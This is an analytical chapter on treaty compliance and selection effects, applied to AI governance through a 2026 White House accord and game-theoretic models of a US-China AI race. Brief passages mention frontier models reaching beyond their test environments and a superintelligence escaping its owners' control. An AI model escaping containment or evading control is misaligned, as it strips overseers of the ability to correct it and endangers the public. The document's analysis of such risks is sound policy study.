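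Downs and colleagues blame the failure of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect the sea from pollution, on its lack of penalties. Governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they created no means of enforcing the few remaining targets. Pollution increased, and fishing boats widely ignored a separate European Union ban on drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. But the plan lacked both demanding rules and penalties, so we cannot tell from its failure which it needed more. Even perfect compliance would not have cleaned up the sea, because the rules permitted the dumping.

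Trade provides better evidence because the same group of countries deepened its cooperation over decades. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. In the Uruguay Round of talks, which ended in 1994, governments agreed to remove many more trade barriers and to replace GATT's weak enforcement system with that of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A ruling would take effect unless every member voted to reject it, and a winning country could retaliate if the loser neither changed its policy nor paid compensation. Downs believes the negotiations would have failed without these provisions. European governments likewise gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish violations when they deepened their union in the Maastricht Treaty.

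Downs and two co-authors also examined fifty environmental treaties that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to steps such as "appropriate action", and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts. They scored each treaty for depth and for strength of enforcement, and the two scores were strongly correlated (0.74). However, they measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since signing, which is closer to a treaty's effectiveness than to what it requires. Governments may also write strong penalties into treaties that they already intend to keep. The correlation still shows that governments often choose penalties for their more ambitious agreements, which would be surprising if penalties were irrelevant.

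Other scholars have applied the argument to the environment more generally. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, notes that there are more than 500 environmental agreements and compliance is apparently high, yet the environment keeps getting worse. Crossen concludes that the agreements are too shallow, although they might have slowed the decline. Victor, in *Enforcing International Law*, describes a standard pattern in which negotiators agree on commitments first, put off enforcement, and then rely on soft measures. Victor thinks the evidence for this pattern is misleading and does not apply to global warming.

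### Deliberate violations

Researchers should learn more from studying violations than from studying treaties, because selection distorts the sample of violations less. States may make few treaties that they are tempted to break, but those treaties should account for a large share of violations. Downs and colleagues find many violations that unclear rules and weak governments cannot explain. Under GATT, the European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States limited sugar imports, and Japan restricted beef and citrus. The governments did this to please domestic industries, and few claimed to have misunderstood what their trading partners expected. Japan also secretly built warships well over the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty.

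Fishing agreements had similar problems. Rich countries that could have monitored their fleets often chose not to, since they saw little point in making their own crews obey rules that other countries would probably ignore. Downs and colleagues regard this as a failure of enforcement. It could also have been an assurance game, in which case better information might have helped. In 1995 Canada, the European Community and the United States settled a North Atlantic dispute with an agreement that addressed both possibilities by combining elaborate checks on catches with stiff fines.

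Downs also argues that ambiguity and incapacity are partly choices. If negotiators chose vague language to hide a disagreement, they are unlikely to agree on a clarification later. A government decides how much money and attention to give the officials who carry out a treaty, and those officials decide how hard to work. Politicians tend to find the capacity for better oversight after a scandal. Aid, which the managerial theory offers as a remedy, can even encourage violations if governments see that countries that fall behind receive money.

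### What penalties leave unexplained

Near the end of their article, Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation and compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The effect is clearest in trade, where they cite the view that the spread of ideas, shifts in exchange rates and worries about productivity did more than other pressures to reduce protection. Downs gives a similar example from arms control, where reconnaissance satellites made treaties easier to accept because each superpower could check on the other with fewer inspectors.

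Downs and colleagues still recommend penalties, because governments know roughly how to impose them and have little idea how to change other countries' preferences or the relative prices of technologies. This is a reasonable policy argument, but it weakens the historical case for penalties. If cheaper substitutes and new ideas explain much of the growth in cooperation, stronger penalties may have accompanied deeper treaties without doing much to cause them. Price changes can also make cooperation harder. Downs and colleagues thought the falling cost of nuclear weapons was already weakening the effort to stop their spread.

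They also admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are much rarer in important areas of regulation than game theorists assume. Neither school can settle this by observation, because nobody can see a government's preferences directly. Chayes and Chayes cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that some states value a shared benefit enough to provide it even if others contribute nothing. Such a state does better by complying whatever the others do, so it is not in a prisoners' dilemma and needs no threat of punishment. A government that feared losing control of its own AI systems might likewise limit them even if its rivals did not limit theirs.

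### Threats that damage cooperation

The managerial school also objects that punishment can destroy the cooperation it is supposed to protect. Chayes and Chayes, quoting the political scientist Robert Axelrod, warn of "a long echo of alternating retaliations". They think this risk is often worse than the minor violation that prompted it. A government may also need the violator's support on something else later.

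Retaliation in kind is particularly awkward when the treaty protects something everyone shares. If one country exceeds its pollution limit and the others respond by polluting more, they harm themselves and every country that complied. Raustiala observes that trade is different, because a country can raise tariffs against the violator, which domestic industries will often welcome. Downs replies that governments can use other penalties, or stop policing their own industries so strictly. The second option would still produce more pollution, and in an AI treaty it would lead to more dangerous training runs in response to the first.

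A state under pressure to comply can also leave the agreement. *Not just carrots and sticks*, a post on the political science blog *The Loop*, gives the example of Japanese whaling. When the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's research whaling in the Antarctic was illegal, Japan replaced the programme with a new one but questioned the court's legitimacy. After a diplomatic backlash, it withdrew from the International Whaling Commission. Crossen, who favours stronger enforcement, concludes from the wider debate that penalties will work only if the states subject to them regard them as legitimate.

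Some critics go further and argue that strong penalties keep states from joining. They would start with almost universal membership and soft obligations, then rely on years of discussion to change what governments want. Downs tests this on 21 of the fifty environmental treaties. Fourteen fit the critics' approach, and nearly a third of those appear to have achieved nothing. The other seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. Their median depth was 53 percent greater on the researchers' crude scale, and their membership had grown by an average of 308 percent. Seven treaties are a small sample, and percentages rise quickly when a group starts small, but the result suggests that penalties need not prevent growth.

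Downs recognises that this strategy works only if the first members benefit even without the states they leave out. Countries with many landmines can gain by banning them among themselves, even if the largest military powers refuse to join. But a small group of developing countries that agreed not to research missile defences would gain very little. A cap on training compute that covered Europe and Japan but not the United States or China would have the same weakness, because the two countries most able to exceed it would be free to do so.

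## Do treaties change behaviour, or do willing states join them?

States that join a treaty usually behave better by its standards than states that don't. The treaty may have changed them, or they may have joined because they already meant to behave that way. The enforcement school's examples are mostly of treaties whose terms required little change, such as arms agreements that let both superpowers build what they had planned. States' choice of which treaties to join creates a similar problem, and political scientists have tried to measure how much of members' good record that choice explains.

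Suppose that 100 states could join a treaty against subsidising fishing fleets. Without the treaty, 60 of them would pay no subsidies and 40 would pay them. Fifty of the 60 join, nobody else does, and no state changes its behaviour. A researcher who compares members with non-members will find that none of the 50 members pays subsidies, while 40 of the 50 non-members (80 percent) do. The treaty appears to cut the share of states paying subsidies by 80 percentage points, although it has no effect.

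Suppose that ten of the forty unwilling states also join, perhaps to please an ally, and that four of them stop paying subsidies because of the treaty. Of the 60 members, 54 now pay no subsidies (90 percent), compared with 10 of the 40 non-members (25 percent). The apparent effect is 65 points, but the true effect is four members out of 60, or about 7 points. This treaty does some good, yet it has a worse compliance record than the useless one and a smaller gap between members and non-members.

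Comparing each state before and after it joined does not solve the problem. If a new government abolishes subsidies and signs the treaty a year later, researchers may credit the treaty with a change that the election caused. Medical researchers avoid this kind of error by deciding at random who gets a drug, but nobody can assign treaties to states that way.

### Currency restrictions and the IMF

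The best-known attempt to separate the two effects concerns Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign debt. For example, it must let a company obtain the foreign currency it needs to pay a supplier abroad. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting Article VIII, but once it accepts, it cannot withdraw. The IMF publishes data on who restricts payments, so researchers can compare countries that have accepted the article with those that have not.

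Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used these data for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 percent), while the others did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent). But countries with healthy economies may find it easier to accept the rule and to keep it. Simmons therefore used a regression to compare countries with similar growth, reserves, trade shocks, use of IMF loans and time since their last restrictions. For two such countries, the estimated chance of restrictions was 87 percent without the commitment and 69 percent with it.

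The effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions. After five years without restrictions, countries were unlikely to bring them back whether or not they had made the promise, and the difference was only about 2 points. Simmons thinks the commitment helps a government through the fragile first years by giving it a reputation to lose with investors and traders. The IMF rarely punished anyone, and countries borrowing from it were more likely to restrict payments.

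One of her findings fits poorly with the managerial school's view. Among countries that had accepted Article VIII, those with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to break it, presumably because a government needs competent officials to control access to foreign currency. A lack of capacity can explain why a state fails to carry out a complicated duty, but it is a poor explanation for violations that take more administration than compliance.

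The regression can adjust only for conditions that someone has measured. Simmons acknowledged in a footnote that the decision to accept the article depended on circumstances, and that her estimate of the article's effect did not model that decision. If some governments were more committed to open markets, they would have been more likely to accept the article and less likely to restrict payments, and the regression would have attributed the effect of that commitment to the treaty.

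### Modelling the decision to join

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and found signs of this. Among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, beginning about four years before they signed. In those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. IMF officials usually pressed members to remove their restrictions before making the legal commitment.

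To estimate what the commitment added, von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. In simplified form, the model is

tendency to sign = measured causes + μ,

tendency to restrict = measured causes + ε,

where μ and ε stand for everything nobody has measured. An ordinary regression gives the right answer only if μ and ε are unrelated. If a government's enthusiasm for open markets raises μ and lowers ε, the regression will exaggerate the treaty's effect.

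Nobody can observe μ or ε, but a researcher can estimate whether they are correlated. Some countries sign even though their measured circumstances made this unlikely. If the same countries also restrict payments less than their circumstances predict, a shared hidden cause accounts for both in the model. Among signers, von Stein estimated the correlation between μ and ε at −0.53, which is strong evidence of such a cause if the model is right. She then estimated that signing would have reduced an average non-signer's chance of restricting payments by 13 percentage points in the first year after restrictions ended, and by almost nothing after that.

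Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. A government has to open its economy before it signs, and governments that do not intend to keep it open will not go to that trouble. Investors can therefore tell from signing which governments are serious, even if signing does little to hold them to their promise.

A screen of this kind would still be useful in an assurance game. If joining a treaty is burdensome enough to deter a government that plans to cheat, then once the other side has joined, each side can be more confident that it will comply. In a prisoners' dilemma, that confidence would not remove the temptation to cheat.

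### Matching similar countries

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that signs in good faith may be tempted to break its promise when the economy turns bad, and having signed may help it resist. They also questioned whether good behaviour before signing is evidence against the treaty having an effect, since a government might lift its restrictions because it wants to join and fears embarrassment if it cannot comply. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because countries behaved less well in the years after signing than in the year they signed. A government that had reformed to protect its reputation would have little reason to relapse so soon.

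Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are more damaging. The model assumes that the unmeasured causes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check. It also assumes that some conditions affect restrictions only through the decision to sign, which they saw no theoretical reason to believe. Finally, it includes a variable that marks the years after a country signed. Only signers have such years, so the variable predicts signing almost perfectly, and the method then has no valid solution.

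Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model with the correlations between μ and ε set to zero, which removes the correction for selection. The estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. (Their replication of the original estimate was slightly lower than the published 13.) Selection therefore accounted for about 4 points, and most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each modelled the time since a country's last restrictions. When they changed only that feature of the 2000 analysis, the effect a year after the last restrictions fell to about 12 points.

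For their own estimate, they compared countries that were as similar as possible. They followed 66 countries from four years before each signed to one year after, then looked for close matches among 1,634 other six-year periods in which a country had not signed. Each pair had to have the same average level of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated probability of signing. To capture a government's enthusiasm for open markets, they included whether it let capital move freely, whether it belonged to GATT, and how democratic it was. Most of the 1,634 periods were too different to use as matches, because the average probability of signing was 2 percent in them and 43 percent among the signers.

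Between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries had matches, depending on how gaps in the data were filled. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and by 24.2 in the next. The 95 percent confidence interval for the next-year estimate runs from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could be small or very large. The interval for the same-year estimate includes zero.

Matching can also miss differences that aren't in the data, as Simmons and Hopkins concede. Two countries can look identical even though one has just appointed a finance minister who is determined to liberalise. Matching also changes which countries the estimate describes. About 66 percent of the matched signers still had restrictions the year before they signed, a far higher share than among signers in general, so a commitment could change their behaviour more. Part of the change may also have been a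 condition of entry, since the IMF generally did not let countries accept the article while they still had restrictions.

| Method | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw comparison | 50 points | Every other difference between the two groups |
| Simmons: adjusting for measured conditions | 18 points, with a peak of 27 | Motives that nobody measured |
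| von Stein: modelling the decision to sign | 13 points in the first year, then almost none | Hidden causes that do not follow the assumed distribution |
| Simmons and Hopkins: matching similar countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next | Motives that nobody measured, and signers without a match |

Even the most generous of these corrections leaves only about half of the raw gap. Still, some effect remains in the first year or two under every method, even though the IMF hardly ever imposed a penalty. That is evidence against a strict version of the enforcement theory, unless the loss of investors' confidence counts as a penalty, as many enforcement theorists would say it does.

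### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a harder test of whether treaties change behaviour, because other governments lose little when a state mistreats its own citizens and have little reason to retaliate. Selection can also make these treaties look less effective than they are, if governments with bad records ratify only to quiet their critics.

In *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior*, Hill (2010) used matching to compare countries that had ratified each of three United Nations treaties with similar countries that had not. Those that ratified the convention on discrimination against women did better on women's political rights. Those that ratified the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights did no better, and in some respects did worse.

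Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to measure a government's general willingness to bind itself, which ordinary matching leaves out. He inferred governments' preferences from the treaties they had joined, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from a voting record, and then compared states with similar preferences. The women's convention still improved women's rights, while the other two treaties had no significant effect.

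So the effect held up for one of the three treaties. This may be because discriminatory laws are public, so local campaigners can cite the treaty against them, whereas torture takes place in secret. A hidden AI training run would be closer to the torture case.

### Who joins and what a treaty asks

In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the field, Simmons (2010) notes that selection affects both a treaty's provisions and the decision to ratify it, and calls the available corrections "highly imperfect". The corrections described so far deal with ratification. They are used to test whether a treaty changed the behaviour of the states that accepted it, taking its text as given.

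Selection of content happens earlier, when negotiators decide what to ask for. If governments reject a cap of 40 units on training runs and settle for 100, a researcher could estimate the effect of the looser cap perfectly and still learn nothing about how those governments would have behaved under the tighter one, because nobody signed a treaty that included it.

Article VIII suffers less from this problem than most treaties. Negotiators wrote it in the 1940s, and many countries accepted it decades later, when they could not adjust the wording to their plans. It then bound them through debt crises they could not have foreseen. The governments that a new AI treaty was meant to restrain would write it themselves, so they could fit it to their plans.

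Researchers also couldn't repeat the IMF studies on a treaty between the United States and China, because it would have only two main parties, no similar country outside it for comparison, and only a few years of data. They would have to compare what each government did with what it had been about to do before the treaty.

### The White House accord

A recent AI accord shows how little can follow from perfect compliance. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for each company to monitor its frontier models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee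 oversee the whole arrangement. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

The accord is a promise by companies, so it does not bind the United States or any other government. It also shows both kinds of selection, since all six signatories are American companies that were willing to sign, and the text requires little that they would have resisted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that its main demands already appeared in state and federal draft rules, and that it specifies no consequence for a company that ignores it. Some signatories may have had to appoint an auditor or create a committee that they would not otherwise have had, so the accord's depth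 may be slightly above zero. But it does not require any company to train a smaller model or to delay training one.

Suppose that all six companies have done everything on the page by September 2027. Someone who wants to know whether a particular company would respect a costly limit on training should hardly change their mind. Say they begin by thinking it as likely as not. If a company that would respect the limit has a 95 percent chance of hiring the auditor, and one that would not has a 90 percent chance, then seeing the auditor arrive raises the probability from 50 percent to

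0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent.

Suppose the company instead cancels a large, already budgeted training run because of a safety commitment. If the first kind of company has a 60 percent chance of doing this and the second kind has a 10 percent chance, the probability that this company is the first kind rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why an action is informative only if a party that didn't intend to keep a demanding promise would be unlikely to take it.

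A fall in accidents after the accord would be weaker evidence that it worked than it might seem. The accord calls on companies to make sure that their models do not break into other systems, and it followed several disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Governments and companies often make promises after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to be followed by better ones even without an agreement. Companies might also report fewer incidents because they were looking for them less carefully.

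The most useful evidence would be a party giving up something it had planned. The plan should be on record from before the agreement, in a budget or an order for chips, because afterwards anyone can claim to have intended more. Giving it up should also be expensive and required by the agreement. On the day of the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That change of plan was possibly costly, but the accord did not require it. Basu also reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would make the delay easier to afford.

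Under a treaty between governments, the equivalent would be a state that bought chips and let inspectors watch it leave them idle. This would be even more convincing if the state kept them idle after a rival announced a better model, when it would be most tempted to switch them on.

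## What states gain by racing or cheating in AI

A government's temptation to switch its idle chips back on depends on what it would gain. If T, the value of an unanswered breakout, is greater than C, the value of mutual restraint, rivals are in a prisoners' dilemma. Otherwise they are in an assurance game. Nobody can observe either value, but several recent models break them into parts that people can debate.

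### What each outcome is worth

In the model that Gan works out in most detail, each country values its survival at 1 and sole control over advanced AI at 4. If neither country gets ahead, each expects half of that control. Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and waiting costs it 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy everything both countries value. Its probability is 10 percent if both wait, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Each country's payoff is the value of the outcome times the probability of avoiding catastrophe, minus the cost of its choice.

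| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T: it advances, unanswered | 0.8 | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both hold back | 0.9 | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the other advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, because a breakout is worth 0.7 more than mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is still worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved.

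The model's inputs are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and these values strongly affect the results. If a government valued survival at 10 instead of 1, with nothing else changed, it would hold back whatever its rival did. If the rival also held back, restraint would be worth 10.6 to the government and a breakout 10.4. If the rival raced, restraint would be worth 7.8 and racing 6.4. The model can show how the factors interact, but it cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

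### When there may be no later round

A temptation of 0.7 would be easy to deter in a repeated game. Suppose the two countries received these payoffs every round, and each answered a violation with one round of racing. At the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, the cheating country would lose about 1.43 from the punishment, twice what it had gained.

In Gan's game, nobody can punish a country once its breakout has succeeded. The winner might be able to disable its rival's data centres or dictate terms. If the cheat thinks its rival might still be able to punish it, the expected punishment is 1.43 times the probability it assigns to that. This outweighs the gain from cheating only if the probability is above 49 percent.

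Other penalties have the same weakness. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that no realistic commitment between states could change their payoffs if survival is at stake. Tariffs, for example, would do little to deter a government that expected to dominate the world in two years.

The other country therefore has to respond before the breakout succeeds, within what Gan calls the response window. If it finds out in time, both countries get R. If it doesn't, the cheating country gets T.

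### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the response window is *w* months. The chance of finding nothing in time is e^(−*mw*), so a cheat can expect

e^(−*mw*)T + (1 − e^(−*mw*))R.

This is no more than C, the payoff for complying, if

*m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / *w*.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring at this rate would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because getting caught leaves a country 1.5 worse off than complying, while getting away with it leaves it only 0.7 better off.

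But a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds, would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, monitoring would have to produce about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. Neither country would pay for this, because in the example each unit of *m* costs each country 27, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. So *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

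Together, the two limits set the shortest window that an agreement can survive at 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, the two countries stop training more capable AI systems during the pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. At first, 81 percent of its progress would come from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and this would slow down as fewer were left to absorb. If it waited a year before cheating, it would have four times the computing power and would need only 8.61 months. The gap in capability would still be the same as on the first day, so comparing the two countries' systems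 would not reveal the change.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement is worth keeping at month 18 but not at month 24. Cooperation can't be sustained after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

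How long cooperation would be supportable depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Cooperation would be supportable only until month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, or if computing power doubled every three months. A treaty that stopped countries from installing chips as well as training models would remove the main reason this period shrinks.

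Gan also treats the moment the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive, but it may not be. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, but then has nobody left to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build an AI system that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 18.9-month date therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it before its rival recovered.

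### Rivals that are nearly equal

In Gan's model, equality between two countries can make agreement harder because it leaves less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could never begin because 4.4 months is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the agreement could begin.

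Two countries with equally capable models have no warning time, because whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. Whether they can cooperate then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. They cannot cooperate if six months is enough, but if it takes 12 months, they can sustain cooperation until month 12.4.

Equality helps in one respect. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of 50 percent, the follower would expect less from cooperation too, so it would be more tempted to cheat. The last supportable date would then fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

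Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader, based on the range of four to eight months that the AI Futures Project proposed for its scenario. Comparing published models would not establish the actual gap between the United States and China, because either country may have a stronger model that it has not released. Whether an agreement is possible on the first day also depends on the follower's computing power. Gan calculates that a follower relying entirely on its own research must be at least 11.6 months behind if it has as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. For a country six months behind, an agreement would therefore be possible with a quarter of the leader's computing power but not with half. For a country three months behind, it would not be possible in any of the three cases. Smuggled chips and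 chips rented abroad, which Mahmood describes, make it hard for the United States to know which case applies to China.

### When cheating stops being worthwhile

All of these calculations assume that T is greater than C. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk is *r* and every other value stays the same, then

T = 5(1 − *r*) − 0.8,

which equals C, or 2.5, when *r* is 34 percent. Gan does not make this calculation, but it follows from the paper's formulas. Above 34 percent, restraint is worth more than a breakout, and the prisoners' dilemma becomes an assurance game.

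| Risk of catastrophe if one country advances alone | T − C | Chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back, without monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.7 | 32% | No level is enough |
| 30% | 0.2 | 12% | No level is enough |
| 34% | 0 | None | 100% |
| 36% | −0.1 | None | 85% |
| 40% | −0.3 | None | 67% |

The last column applies the condition for an assurance game given earlier. The change from one game to the other is more gradual than the games' names suggest. At a risk of 30 percent, a small chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. At 36 percent, neither country needs deterring, but each will hold back only if it is at least 85 percent sure that the other will too. Inspectors would be useful in both cases, to deter cheating at the lower risk and to reassure each country about the other at the higher one.

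A greater risk from racing can make cooperation harder. Suppose a lone advance carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and the risk in a race rises from 40 percent to more than about 53 percent. R then falls below S, so a country that discovered a breakout would rather let it succeed than join the race, and its rival could cheat without fearing the response. Gan finds the same problem when using the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat of joining one credible, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. Danger removes the temptation to cheat only if a government believes that its own secret programme is dangerous, as well as an open race.

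Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They point out that people who want the United States to race assume superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and if it didn't, the few people controlling it could use it to overthrow their own government.

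Their argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage. A government that hoped for a large but limited advantage might see less danger in pursuing it and still find cheating worthwhile. The threat of attack also matters less if a programme is secret, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project that large.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a much lower threshold. The threshold depends on how bad catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If the two are equal, the race becomes an assurance game once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Gan's threshold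 is high because Gan's numbers make catastrophe only one and a half times as bad. A peaceful division of control is worth 3 to a surviving country, so sole control adds 2 and catastrophe takes away 3.

In the post's model, how bad it would be to lose the race affects only how confident a government must be that its rival is holding back, not the threshold.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and vary how bad the catastrophe would be. In their model of two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, both countries race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does too. Above 8.9 times, each pauses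 whatever the other does. A country that is behind must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause, because pausing means giving up its chance to overtake. When the gap is large, the leader may pause while the other country continues.

### The advantage of defecting first

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, combine the temptation to cheat and the speed of discovery in one condition. The guarantees are processors built into AI chips that could prove what a chip had computed, or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping an agreement at 1, and treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, with a value of 0. Once one side defects, the other finds out and a race begins. If winning is worth *v*, the risk of catastrophe in the race is *d*, and the side that defected first wins with probability *f*,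 the agreement is stable when

*v*(1 − *d*)*f* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that 1.5 is a reasonable value for *v*, since states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and that *d* is at least 10 percent. The agreement is then stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If monitoring is nearly instant, defecting first brings little advantage and *f* stays close to 50 percent, well within the limit. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, which leaves little room for slow detection. If the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*v*, or one third when *v* is 1.5, even certain victory would not justify defecting. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*v*, which does not follow from their condition.)

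The probability *f* has the same role as the response window in Gan's model, since a cheat is more likely to win if the others respond late. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that chips that automatically block forbidden training may make an agreement less stable than chips that only report it. If a state secretly found a way round the block, its rivals' chips would still be blocked, and the rivals would need time to unblock them. With chips that only report, they could restart training immediately.

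The model is easier to use than Gan's, but it leaves out the cost of monitoring and how the window changes over time. It also sets the value of defeat too low, at 0. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that this makes defecting more attractive. If defeat were worth 0.3, for example, the limit on *f* would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

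### Why beliefs decide

Governments act on the risk they perceive. Suppose advancing alone carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, but a government's advisers put it at 10 percent. With Gan's other values, the government thinks a breakout is worth 3.7 and restraint 2.5, so it is tempted to cheat, even though a breakout is actually worth only 1.7. If the advisers instead overestimated the risk, the government would hold back from a fairly safe programme.

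One country that thinks the risk of AI is low is enough to start a race. Suppose country A believes the risk is 40 percent and country B believes it is 10 percent. A would like to hold back, but it can see that B would gain by cheating. Without enough monitoring to deter B, A will race too, because racing is better than holding back alone. A therefore needs to know what B believes as well as what B is doing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expect countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning each country knows the risks and knows that the other knows them.

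The US and Chinese governments may not agree on what winning the race would bring. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence, they have less reason to cheat to get it first, but also less reason to fear an accident while developing it.

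Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving in favour of a pause. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. These are signs of concern among researchers, voters and diplomats, but not evidence of what a head of government thinks would happen if a national laboratory secretly went ahead. In a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited by Aarne and Petrie, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. If a government put the risk from its own programme at 5 percent, that estimate would be far below the 34 percent threshold that follows from Gan's values, but above the threshold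 in the LessWrong post if the government considered catastrophe 99 times as bad as winning was good.

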